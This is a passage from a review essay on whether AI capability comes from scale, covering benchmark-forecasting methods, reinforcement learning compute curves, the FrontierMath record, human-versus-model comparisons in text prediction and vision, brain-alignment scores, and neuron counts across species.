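A and α differ from test to test. When the right-hand side is 3, accuracy is 5%. Increasing compute enough to halve the right-hand side raises accuracy to 22%, and further halvings raise it to 47%, 69% and 83%. The formula therefore gives a smooth curve in which accuracy rises slowly, then steeply, then slowly again. Across twelve benchmarks, the team predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as any model used to fit the formula. The error averaged two percentage points and was largest on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, at 5.6 points.

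However, they excluded any run that scored within five points of chance from the fit. Their method works once an ability has begun to show, so it does not address Wei's worry about abilities that have not yet appeared.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, found a way to get a signal out of models that score zero. They give each model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence its choice of words, and vary the amount of help. Accuracy rises smoothly with help, and more help acts much like a larger model. The team fits one surface to size and help together, then reads off the prediction for a large model with no help.

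A prediction based on models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP came within three points of the actual GSM8K score, 25.9%, of a model trained with a thousand times as much compute. An ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across several model families and harder tests, hints that required only a written solution cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3. This is the strongest evidence so far that sudden gains on these tests are mostly the result of poor measurement. But the method requires a test with known solutions, so it cannot show when a model will solve a problem that nobody has solved.

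There may also be no simple formula for predicting ability from loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained to predict how accuracy curves continue, using the losses on individual tokens instead of their average. Its mean error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped fit. Forecasts of test scores have clearly improved since Lourie's survey, but each method needs a family of similarly built models.

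### Reinforcement learning has its own curves

Everything above concerns models trained to predict text. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model to maximize reward, usually the share of problems it solves. That share cannot exceed 100%, so its curve has to flatten.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of graphics-processor time on the shape of this curve. They fitted

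R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

where R is the pass rate after compute C, R₀ is the starting rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has arrived, and B sets the steepness. With B = 2, close to the value for their best recipe, a model has made 10% of its total gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid. So the bulk of the improvement takes about a ninefold increase in compute, after which more compute buys little.

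The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run on an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000 hours. The ceiling depended on the method. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised one early recipe's ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Some methods that led with little compute fell behind with more. A larger pretrained model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute, so the benefits of pretraining carry over to reinforcement learning.

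This is less than pretraining forecasts have achieved. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from runs with a ten-thousandth of its compute, while Khatri's team extrapolated by a factor of two or three. Khatri's team also measured success on held-out problems from the same collection the model practised on. Runs with small batches kept improving on these problems while stalling on other tests.

A developer who stops training early can't tell from the curve how far the pass rate is from its ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a formula with no ceiling, in which the pass rate rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles, fits the early data about as well as the S-shaped one. In mathematics, both formulas predict reliably up to twice the compute used so far, but they are less reliable in coding and planning.

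Ord thinks reinforcement learning has a deeper weakness. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. In pretraining, each token provides at most 16 bits at the start and about 3 bits for most of the run. In reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail tasks, the model may write 10,000 tokens before learning whether it succeeded, which provides at most one bit. It gets the full bit only when it succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, the average attempt provides 0.08 bits. For agents that write a million tokens per task, Ord estimates that information per unit of compute falls by a factor of around a million.

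Ord's own caveats weaken the argument considerably. These figures are limits on what a model could learn and are weak evidence of what it does learn. Partial credit can supply more than one bit. One bit about whether a proof works is also more useful than three bits about the wording of a forum comment. Reinforcement learning has plainly worked, and Ord explains that it adds depth in the skills developers choose to train but sacrifices the breadth that pretraining gave automatically.

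That prediction has some support. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up when developers turned to reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, but not on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks that they had not targeted in training. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led in mathematics while trailing Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. But the gap was small, and Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test built from unfamiliar environments, which is hard to explain if its skills are narrow.

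### Two cases against scale

Ord makes a broader criticism in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). He accepts the scaling laws as accurate but argues that they show very poor returns from added compute. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, halving the loss takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before. In most fields, a 70-fold increase in resources that brought one perceptible improvement would count as failure. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed each year, but it still rises just as steeply as loss falls. Ord suggests that a learner with much better returns may exist, and takes the human mind as proof that it is possible, since it does not need an entire internet of data.

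The arithmetic is right, but halving the total loss is an odd target. Part of that loss is irreducible, and by the Chinchilla constants it takes only 50 to 90 times the compute to halve the rest. As the ten-step table shows, a small fall in loss can also bring a large gain in finished work. Ord grants that progress over time has been impressive and that its value may grow much faster than the technical measures. His point about cost still holds, because a developer who relies on scale alone must keep multiplying the budget, and at some point the money, power or data will run out.

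Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, disputes the link between size and performance. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) asked whether bigger is always better. The later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that small models now routinely outperform far larger ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon, with 180 billion, and Aya 23, also with 8 billion, outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. Dubach, in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker credits techniques that add little training compute, such as instruction tuning and step-by-step reasoning, and expects future gains from computation at the time of use and from synthetic data made to order.

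These comparisons are good evidence that methods and data can outweigh a twentyfold difference in parameters, but weaker evidence that size has stopped helping, because the small models are newer and differ from the large ones in almost every respect. Parameter count is also a poor measure of scale, as shown when Chinchilla outperformed the larger Gopher. Distillation, one of the techniques Hooker lists, trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, so the larger model must be trained first. When the training recipe stays fixed, as in the model families that Krajewski's and van Adrichem's teams studied, bigger models are generally better.

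### FrontierMath from 5% to 97.6%

A recent record in mathematics tests both criticisms. Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025 with 50 problems and kept 48 of them private. The hardest would take a specialist several days. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to the news outlet QbitAI. Later, Gemini 3 Pro scored 19%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 problems that remained private.

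The test changed during those fourteen months. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another seven in June 2026. These changes explain little of the rise. Even if early models could not have got credit for any of those 19 problems, a score of 5% on all 50 would be only 8% on the other 31. Epoch had also raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025, because models kept reaching it.

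Leaked answers are also an unlikely explanation. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, with solutions. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the private problems OpenAI had not seen, compared with 25% of those it had. Anthropic had no such access, and its Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the corrected version.

How much of the rise scale explains depends on what was scaled. Ord quotes an Epoch estimate that training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, pretraining compute grows fivefold in fourteen months, which by the Chinchilla formula removes about a fifth to a quarter of the reducible loss if the training recipe stays fixed. If each problem took ten independent steps, going from 5% to 97.6% would mean cutting the error per step from 26% to 0.24%, a hundredfold reduction. The ten steps are only an illustration, but the reductions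 in loss and error differ so much that pretraining compute alone probably explains a small part of the rise.

Using more computation for repeated attempts does not seem to be enough either. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* found that, on the easier tiers, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run of any model had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only system in that comparison with web search, solved 14 that no other system had. Organising the work through an agent system also helped. AgentWiki's *Frontier Math* gives 48% on Tier 4 for the agent system AI co-mathematician, against 19% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own.

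The remaining candidates are reinforcement learning, better data, longer reasoning and whatever made OpenAI's pretraining loss fall faster in 2026. OpenAI credits research in both pretraining and reinforcement learning but doesn't say how much each contributed. Method and scale are also hard to separate here, because reinforcement learning is a method that uses compute. Khatri's team notes that OpenAI increased the compute for it more than tenfold between two successive models, o1 and o3. Most of the rise probably came from new methods and data, along with a lot of compute spent on those methods.

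Hooker's view that progress would come from outside pretraining looks right on this record, but the idea that compute is losing importance does not. Progress was very fast despite the poor exponents Ord described, though they may help explain why developers looked for something else to scale. The change matters to the larger argument about brains because it was bigger than a routine adjustment of the recipe but needed no new principle of learning. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to master Atari games and Go years earlier.

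A near-perfect score on Tier 4 doesn't mean a system can solve harder mathematics problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) gave five AI systems 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that no mathematician had solved as of August 2026, with a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two of them (3%).

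## How do brains and networks compare on the same task?

If brains are more skilled than networks once both have learned a task, people should score higher on the same test, regardless of how much data each needed to learn it. Researchers have run such tests on guessing the next word and on naming objects in distorted pictures. They have also compared activity inside networks with brain recordings.

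### Guessing the next token

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues used a game to test people on the task language models are trained to do. Players read a passage from the web, guessed the single most likely next token, saw the right answer, and then guessed the token after it. Sixty people made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% right on text from the same collection, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every player. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who played for about five hours scored between 26% and 32%.

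Guesses alone don't give a person's loss, though, and nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens. In a second game, players therefore saw two candidates, one from the original text and one generated by GPT-2 small, and chose one of eleven confidence levels from 1% to 99%. If a player thinks token x is r(x) times as likely as the right token y, the player's probability for y is

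h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The team estimated this sum from a few tokens per passage, weighting them to correct for the way GPT-2 had picked them. People's loss came out higher than that of GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters.

A model of about that size has a loss of roughly 4.9 bits per token on mixed text, or 1.2 bits per character at four characters per token. People's loss is therefore well above the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern estimated for them. The second game probably exaggerates the difference between people and models, because it penalizes players for being over- or underconfident and some found the scoring hard to follow. The first game also put people at a slight disadvantage, because they don't know how a tokenizer splits words. The gap was considerably smaller on tokens that were whole words.

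People get no training in predicting text this way, and five hours of practice hardly makes up for that. A speaker needs only one sensible way to continue a sentence, while a language model must spread its probability over every continuation that someone might have written. This is a good reason not to treat the scores as a measure of language ability, since GPT-2 was much worse than people at writing coherent text.

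The brain may still predict words better than a person can consciously guess them. Reading times offer a way to check, because people read predictable words faster and don't have to state a guess or a probability. Oh and Linzen (2025), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, report that as early language models got better at prediction, their probabilities matched reading times more closely. From about 2022 the trend reversed, and models that predicted better matched reading times less closely, because the text was more predictable to them than to readers.

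Oh and Linzen attribute this to memory. Many readers don't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, but a large model can predict the town's name, and such models predict proper names much better than readers do. A transformer also keeps every earlier word of a passage available, while people forget much of what they have just read. Models match readers better when researchers train them on less text or weaken their access to earlier words. So there is no sign of a hidden human advantage in next-word prediction, but part of the models' lead comes from storing more facts and retaining more of the passage. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) raises the same doubt about the guessing game. It also weakens Gwern's suggestion that the last few tenths of a bit consist mostly of understanding.

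### Naming distorted objects

Object recognition is a fairer comparison because people practise it all their lives. For *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues tested 90 people and 52 networks on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, silhouettes and pictures with added noise. Human viewers saw an image for a fifth of a second, then chose one of 16 categories, such as chair or dog.

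Standard networks trained on about a million pictures did worse than people. Using more training pictures improved performance the most. Networks trained on 14 million to 940 million pictures matched or beat people on most of the test sets, even when their design was conventional. Changing the training objective helped less. Networks trained without labels did about as well as those trained with them. Training against adversarial examples made networks more vulnerable to ordinary distortions, and turning a picture by 90 degrees halved these networks' accuracy.

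Geirhos's team also checked whether people and networks failed on the same images. They used a measure called error consistency:

κ = (o − e) / (1 − e)

Here o is the share of images on which two observers are both right or both wrong, and e is the share expected by chance, given how accurate each one is. Two observers who are each right 95% of the time would agree on 90.5% of images by chance. If they agree on 95%, κ is about 0.47. More accurate networks made more human-like errors on the five sets where people still outperformed the networks, but not on the twelve sets where networks had overtaken people. Reading times showed a similar pattern, as models became more human-like until they outperformed people at the task.

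There were two reasons to doubt that networks had caught up. People had seen each image for only a fifth of a second, which left the brain little time for a second look, and the hundreds of millions of web pictures used to train networks already included many blurred and noisy ones. To address both, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, invented six distortions that hardly occur online, such as rebuilding a picture from tiles of other pictures or from bent vertical lines, and gave 19 people two and a half seconds with each image. The best network did about as well as the best person on three of the distortions and far better on the other three, though people still beat every network on the most severe version of the vertical lines.

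The comparison slightly favours the networks, because it sets the best of some sixty networks against the best of 19 people, and the best of a larger group tends to look better. Some networks probably also used background details that people ignored. Even so, the results show no clear human lead, and the general-purpose models tested, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now several generations old. However, the test used unfamiliar pictures in a familiar task, and people may still cope better with unfamiliar tasks.

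The difference in errors between people and networks has lasted longer than the difference in accuracy. Error consistency between the two in Li's experiment ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as for the older models. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed Geirhos's data in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* and grouped the distortions by how hard people found them. In 11 of the 65 conditions people did no better than chance, so we can learn little from their errors there about how they see. In moderately hard conditions, two people were more alike in which images they got wrong than a person and a network were, for every type of distortion. Networks trained on pictures and text together came closest to people across the range of difficulty.

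### Comparing the activity inside

Two systems can give the same answers by different means, so neuroscientists also compare what happens inside them. Brain alignment is a score for how well a network's internal activity predicts recorded brain activity. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Researchers show the same images to the network and to an animal or person, and record both.
2. For each recording site, they fit a linear formula, called the mapping, that predicts the brain's response from the activity in one layer of the network.
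3. They use the formula to predict responses to images that they left out of the fit, and correlate the predictions with the recordings.
4. They divide the correlation by the noise ceiling, the highest correlation the recordings allow. A brain never responds to an image in exactly the same way twice, so even a perfect model would fall short of 1. If the ceiling is 0.8, a correlation of 0.4 earns a score of 0.5.

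Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 networks to recognise objects and compared them with recordings from four visual areas of the monkey brain. They also scored behavioural similarity, which is how closely a network's confusions between objects resemble those of primates. With C as training compute in units of 10¹³ FLOP, their fitted curves were

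behavioural similarity = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural similarity = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Behavioural similarity | Neural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 0.19 | 0.35 |
| 10¹⁹ | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |

With more training compute, behavioural similarity keeps rising, while neural similarity levels off at 0.48. Neural similarity also levelled off in networks that learned without labels. The behavioural curve eventually reaches a perfect score, but this means little in practice, because by the same formula even a score of 0.9 would take about 10³² FLOP, far more than any training run so far.

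*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, November 2026), a broader test from the same laboratory, compared over 600 networks with eight sets of recordings, some from electrodes in monkeys and some from human brain scans and sensors on or near the scalp. The networks' alignment with all eight sets rose with pretraining and then levelled off. Training on more pictures raised alignment more than adding parameters did. Different network designs had quite different alignment scores after a little training, but the scores converged as training increased.

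Language models show a similar pattern, though less consistently. *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* (2026) reports that models with 3 billion parameters predict brain activity as well as models with 7 to 14 billion, and clearly better than models with 1 billion. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study in which alignment with the brain's language areas peaked between 2 and 8 billion tokens of training, then stayed flat or fell over the rest of the 300 billion tokens. But *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) reports that alignment rises with both model size and the length of the input text.

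### Why similarity might level off

One explanation of these results is that capable systems end up alike. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reason that far fewer solutions work for a thousand tasks at once than for one, so broad training pushes different networks towards the same solution. Larger networks are more likely to find that solution, and they also tend towards simple ones. Brains perform many of the same tasks, so they should resemble capable networks too.

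To test the idea, Huh's team took captioned pictures and listed each picture's nearest neighbours according to a vision model and each caption's nearest neighbours according to a language model. They then scored the overlap between the two lists from 0 to 1. Better language models shared more neighbours with vision models, although neither kind had trained on the other's data. But the score reached only 0.16. If each list has ten neighbours drawn from a thousand items, chance alone would give about 0.01, so the overlap is well above chance but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference.

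Part of the apparent convergence was an artefact. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that wide networks look similar by chance on many measures, and that deep networks have more layers to search for a good match. They shuffled the pairings so that the captions no longer matched the pictures, and counted only similarity above the level this produced. Most of the convergence in overall geometry then disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained, which supports a weaker version of the hypothesis.

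*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models can represent a text similarly and still reason differently about it. It also found that untrained models were more alike (with a similarity score of 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so some of the resemblance must come from shared design rather than learning. But Gröger's team found that width inflates the similarity measure used for these scores, so the size of the difference is doubtful.

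*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) argues that convergence would imply that larger models, and models trained on more kinds of task, should align better with brains. The plateaus are evidence against this, at least beyond a moderate size. Networks and brains may instead share much of their early processing and then solve the rest of the task differently. Their mismatched errors on distorted images are the best evidence for this account, because comparing errors doesn't require a fitted mapping between network and brain activity.

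A network can also have a high alignment score and still differ from the brain. Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes language models trained only on text that predicted activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. The models represented word length, and longer written words usually have more sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted the word-length information, the models could no longer predict the activity. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that neuroscientists are still divided on whether models that predict brain responses will help explain them.

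The plateau may also be partly due to limits of measurement. Gokce and colleagues got their largest gains by using more recordings to fit the mapping, without changing the network. As recordings accumulate, the fitted curves climb towards a perfect score for four of the six datasets in that analysis and level off at about 0.8 and 0.9 for the other two. The earlier ceiling of 0.48 therefore seems less likely to be a property of the networks, since the 2024 mappings used at most 2,560 images. Similarly, the models in *OmniMouse* (2026), which were trained directly on recordings from the visual cortex of 73 mice, kept improving with more recordings while gains from model size ran out.

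When Gokce and colleagues trained networks on brain recordings as well as pictures, the networks' alignment with the brain usually rose, even on recordings from other experiments. Brain activity seems to contain something that training on pictures alone misses. But the gain was tiny, from 0.529 to 0.535 for one network, so this is weak evidence of a large difference. Alignment scores are probably low largely because there are too few recordings, and partly because brains and networks do the task differently. Nobody has yet separated the two causes well enough to say how much each contributes.

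None of these accounts implies that a network's ability stops improving when its similarity to the brain does. A perfect copy of the brain, including its mistakes, would get the highest possible alignment score, so a network that outperforms people must differ from them somewhere. In the 2024 experiments, networks kept getting more accurate after their neural similarity had flattened. The extra training on brain recordings in 2026 raised one network's alignment by 0.006 but lowered its accuracy from 78.3% to 76.9%. Similarity doesn't guarantee ability either, since some networks in the 2024 study had high neural alignment before they were trained on any images.

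## Did human intelligence come from a larger brain and a longer childhood?

Animals differ in brain size and length of childhood much as networks differ in parameters and training. If scale accounts for human intelligence, humans should rank first on some measure of scale, but they do not have the heaviest brains. An elephant's brain is two to three times as heavy as a human's, and those of several whale species are four to six times as heavy. The number of neurons might be a better measure, but until about twenty years ago neuroscientists had reliable counts for very few species.

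### Counting neurons by dissolving the brain

The older method is to slice a brain thinly, count the neurons in small windows under a microscope and multiply up. Some regions are much denser than others, so the answer depends on where the windows fall. In 2005 the neuroscientists Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a way round this, which is to destroy the structure before counting:

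1. The researcher cuts the brain into blocks and grinds each one in detergent, which breaks up the cells but leaves their nuclei whole.
2. A dye that binds to DNA makes the nuclei glow. The researcher shakes the liquid until it is uniform, counts the nuclei in several tiny samples and multiplies up to the full volume. Each cell has one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells.
3. An antibody marks the nuclei that contain a protein specific to neurons. The share of marked nuclei gives the number of neurons.

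Suppose a 100-nanolitre sample contains 200 nuclei. That is two million per millilitre, or 100 million cells in 50 millilitres of liquid. If 40% of the nuclei carry the marker, the block had 40 million neurons. A few types of neuron lack the marker, but they are too rare to affect the totals, according to *Dogs Have the Most Neurons, Though Not the Largest Brain* (2017).

Herculano-Houzel's group estimated that the human brain has 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer sheet involved in reasoning and planning. The total is uncertain because it comes from the brains of only four men. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculated that four such counts place the average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. Lent's group later used the same method on five elderly women and got 67 billion. Their brains were lighter, but correcting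 for weight raises the figure only to 79 billion. Errors of this size matter little in a comparison with chimpanzees, which have an estimated 28 billion neurons, according to Herculano-Houzel's chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2013).

### A scaled-up primate brain

The counts showed that brain mass is proportional to the number of neurons raised to a power that differs between groups of animals. The power is about 1.6 in rodents and 1.1 in primates, according to a written debate between Shulman and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and 1.5 and 1.0 in Herculano-Houzel's chapter. By the first pair of figures, a tenfold increase in neurons makes a rodent brain about 40 times as heavy, because the neurons also get larger, but a primate brain only about 13 times as heavy. A capuchin monkey's 52-gram brain has over three times as many cortical neurons as a capybara's 76-gram brain.

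The human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. It also has about one non-neuronal cell for each neuron, like other primates' brains, and a fifth to a quarter of its neurons are in the cortex, as in most mammals. Herculano-Houzel therefore calls it a scaled-up primate brain, and suggests that human abilities may come simply from having more neurons than any other primate. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so the brain's 86 billion use about 516, a quarter of what the body burns. An ancestor with an orangutan-sized brain would have needed another 360 kilocalories a day to support the 60 billion neurons added since. Herculano-Houzel thinks only cooking made this possible.

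The fit is looser than the phrase implies, because the phrase comes from charts with logarithmic axes, on which a 50% difference looks small. The primate formula in Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues' *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (2025) predicts 24.5 billion cortical neurons for a brain of human weight, about 50% more than the 16.3 billion actually counted. People clearly have no surplus of cortical neurons for their brain weight. But counting nuclei would not reveal any change in how neurons connect or learn.

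### Why other animals stopped short

Shulman's argument to Patel starts from these counts. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and organized in the same way, and humans spend longer learning. If a larger brain and longer learning were enough to produce human intelligence, Shulman has to explain why so few animals evolved both.

He answers that animals with a long childhood would usually die before they could breed. If half the young of some small mammal die every three months, an animal that learns for thirty months before breeding has to survive ten such periods, a chance of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. To make up for this, its skills would have to give it about a thousand times as many offspring. If only 5% died in each period, 60% would survive all ten, and two-thirds more offspring would be enough.

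Our ancestors were large, long-lived animals with hands. Language and tools made learning more valuable, because a child taught by adults picks up more useful skills in a year than one who must discover everything alone. Hunting and fire supplied the extra energy for a larger brain. A larger brain and a longer childhood each made the other more worthwhile. According to Shulman, apes never got this far because they do not actively teach. A chimpanzee may copy a neighbour that fishes for termites with a stick, but the group easily loses the skill. Whales have large brains but no hands, so they can do less with what they learn.

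An AI developer who doubles a training run roughly doubles the bill, whereas a small mammal that doubles its childhood may lose nearly all its young. Shulman adds that, by Chinchilla's ratio of data to parameters, a human-sized brain should train for many millions of years, so animals are badly under-trained. This figure depends on treating a synapse as a parameter, which may be wrong. It also implies that brains get far more from their training than the networks behind Chinchilla's ratio do.

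The explanation works less well for large animals. Shulman suggested to Yudkowsky that intelligence might be worth only a quarter to a tenth as much to an elephant or a killer whale as to a person. But an elephant weighs about 40 times as much as a person, and energy use grows roughly as weight to the power of 3/4, so an elephant uses about 16 times as much energy. The same number of extra neurons would therefore take up about a sixteenth as large a share of its food. On these figures, elephants should have gained from more neurons even if intelligence was worth less to them. Shulman called his evolutionary explanations "not fully satisfying" and leaned towards the scaling account, though he didn't think it had been conclusively shown.

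### Elephants, whales and birds

One version of the neuron-count theory failed when tested on elephants. In a 2013 chapter, Herculano-Houzel predicted that humans have more neurons than any other animal, but a year later her group counted about three times as many in an African elephant. However, 98% of the elephant's neurons were in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that does much of the fine control of movement, perhaps including that of the trunk. The elephant's cortex is twice as heavy as ours but has a third as many neurons. The theory could still be true if only cortical neurons matter, which is plausible, but revising it to fit the elephant result supports it less than a correct prediction would have.

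Whales looked like a more serious problem. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, used brain slices from ten long-finned pilot whales to estimate that the species has 37.2 billion cortical neurons, about twice the human figure. They concluded that neuron numbers do not explain human superiority. Avelino-de-Souza's team, which included Herculano-Houzel, later dissolved half the brain of a minke whale to count its neurons. They arrived at 3.2 billion cortical neurons, compared with 12.8 billion in an earlier study of slices from the same species. The lower figure is close to what the team expected from whales' hoofed relatives on land, such as giraffes.

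| Animal | Brain weight (g) | Cortical neurons (billions) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | Dissolved tissue |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | Dissolved tissue |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | Dissolved tissue |
| Killer whale | 6,052 | 4.7 | Prediction from brain weight |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | Dissolved tissue |
| Short-finned pilot whale | 2,818 | 3.0 | Prediction from brain weight |
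| Long-finned pilot whale | 3,608 | 37.2 | Slices |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | Dissolved tissue |

Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the higher figures to sparse sampling. The earlier minke study used 12 or 13 sections out of more than 3,000 and counted at most 215 neurons per brain, while Mortensen and colleagues counted an average of 198 per whale. Small counts cannot fully explain the higher figures, because a fair sample of 200 cells has a random error of only about 7%. Either the samples were unrepresentative or one of the methods miscounts whale neurons. The two methods roughly agreed on the number of other cells in the minke whale's brain, so dissolving the tissue is unlikely to have destroyed most of the nuclei.

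The recount covers only one minke whale, which is a baleen whale, while pilot whales are toothed. Still, it persuaded Caspar, Gutiérrez-Ibáñez and colleagues, who had criticized the theory, to withdraw their earlier argument that whales have more cortical neurons than people without being more intelligent (*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues*, 2025). Until someone dissolves a pilot whale's brain to count its neurons, the best guess is that no whale has as many cortical neurons as a person.

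Birds give the scaling view some independent support. Their small brains are densely packed with neurons and lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. Yet crows learn from one another which people are dangerous and can plan how many calls to make, as Werbos and Wack recount in *Beyond scaling* (2026). If such different brains can both produce flexible behaviour, the layout of the mammalian cortex is probably not essential to it. Dense packing also shortens the distance signals travel, so a bird or monkey may think faster than a large whale with as many neurons.

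Neuron counts are an imprecise guide to intelligence. Caspar and colleagues calculate that body weight accounts for about 90% of the variation in forebrain neurons among primates. Species with more neurons are therefore mostly bigger, so it is hard to tell whether neuron number or body size matters. They know of only one study that compared directly measured neuron numbers with behaviour while allowing for shared ancestry. In that study, birds with more neurons invented more ways of feeding in the wild, but both the total number and the number relative to body size mattered.

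### Brain size among people

People with larger brains do slightly better on cognitive tests. Shulman puts the correlation in large brain-scan studies at 0.25 to 0.3, so brain size accounts for 6 to 9% of the variation in scores. He treats doubling the brain's size as an increase of about eight standard deviations. At a correlation of 0.25, that would add two standard deviations of ability, or 30 IQ points, but it would also raise the brain's share of the body's energy use from 20% to 40%. He thinks that for most of history, this extra energy was better used to resist disease and famine.

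The same arithmetic is a problem for his argument, because it implies that shrinking a human brain to a third of its size, about that of a chimpanzee's, would lower ability by roughly three standard deviations. People who score that low usually still talk, unlike chimpanzees. Extending a slope so far beyond the range of normal brains is risky, but the result suggests that something besides size separates the two species.

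Brain weight may also be a poor measure of neuron number. In the data Goriely obtained from Lent's group, the lightest of the five women's brains, at 1,014 grams, had 72 billion neurons, and the heaviest, at 1,403 grams, had 63 billion. If this is typical, neuron number could have a stronger effect on scores than the modest correlation between brain size and scores suggests. Nobody can test this yet, because there is no way to count the neurons in a living person.

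### Genes, cells and wiring

Werbos and Wack reject the scaling account altogether. They divide mammal brains into four architectures (rodent, primate, human and whale) and argue that no lineage moved from one to the next by scaling up the one it had. They rank the architectures but decline to rank the animals' intelligence.

Their best evidence for a human change comes from a comparison of neurons in ten species. Ion channels are the pores through which electric charge enters and leaves a cell. In nine of the species, larger neurons have more channels in each patch of membrane, which keeps the total per cubic millimetre of cortex constant. Human neurons have far fewer than this rule predicts, so they should use less energy. Werbos and Wack suggest that the energy saved went to more long-range wiring. The input branches of human neurons also work more independently of one another, so one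 human neuron may do some of the work of several neurons.

These findings show that human neurons differ from monkey neurons in more than number. But the ten species included no apes, so the change may be older than the human lineage, and the link to long-range wiring is a conjecture. Neurons that use less energy would also make a larger brain easier to sustain, which fits the scaling account quite well. Other parts of the paper are weaker. Its account of whales relies on the 37 billion figure and does not mention the minke recount. It also claims that rodents learn only from their own experience, but rats learn food preferences from one another.

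*Of mice and men* (2025) reports further differences between human and mouse cortex. Human neurons have more branches and are much further apart, and 30% of them are local inhibitory cells, compared with 12% in the mouse. A comparison with mice can't show which of these differences arose in people rather than in earlier primates. The genetic evidence is also mixed. Two genes that people have and chimpanzees lack, NOTCH2NL and ARHGAP11B, increase the supply of cells that produce cortical neurons, which adds scale. A third, SRGAP2C, changes the neurons themselves by making their synapses mature more slowly and grow more densely.

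Some changes in wiring follow from size alone. In primates, the number of cortical neurons that send long-range connections grows as the total number of cortical neurons to the power of 0.84. A cortex with ten times the neurons has only seven times as many long-range ones, so their share falls by about 30%. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* also found sparser long-distance wiring and tighter local clusters in larger brains across 14 primate species. AI developers also adjust a network's design when they enlarge it. Werbos and Wack are probably right that architecture changed, but much of that change may be the kind that normally accompanies an increase in size.

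### Culture as the explanation

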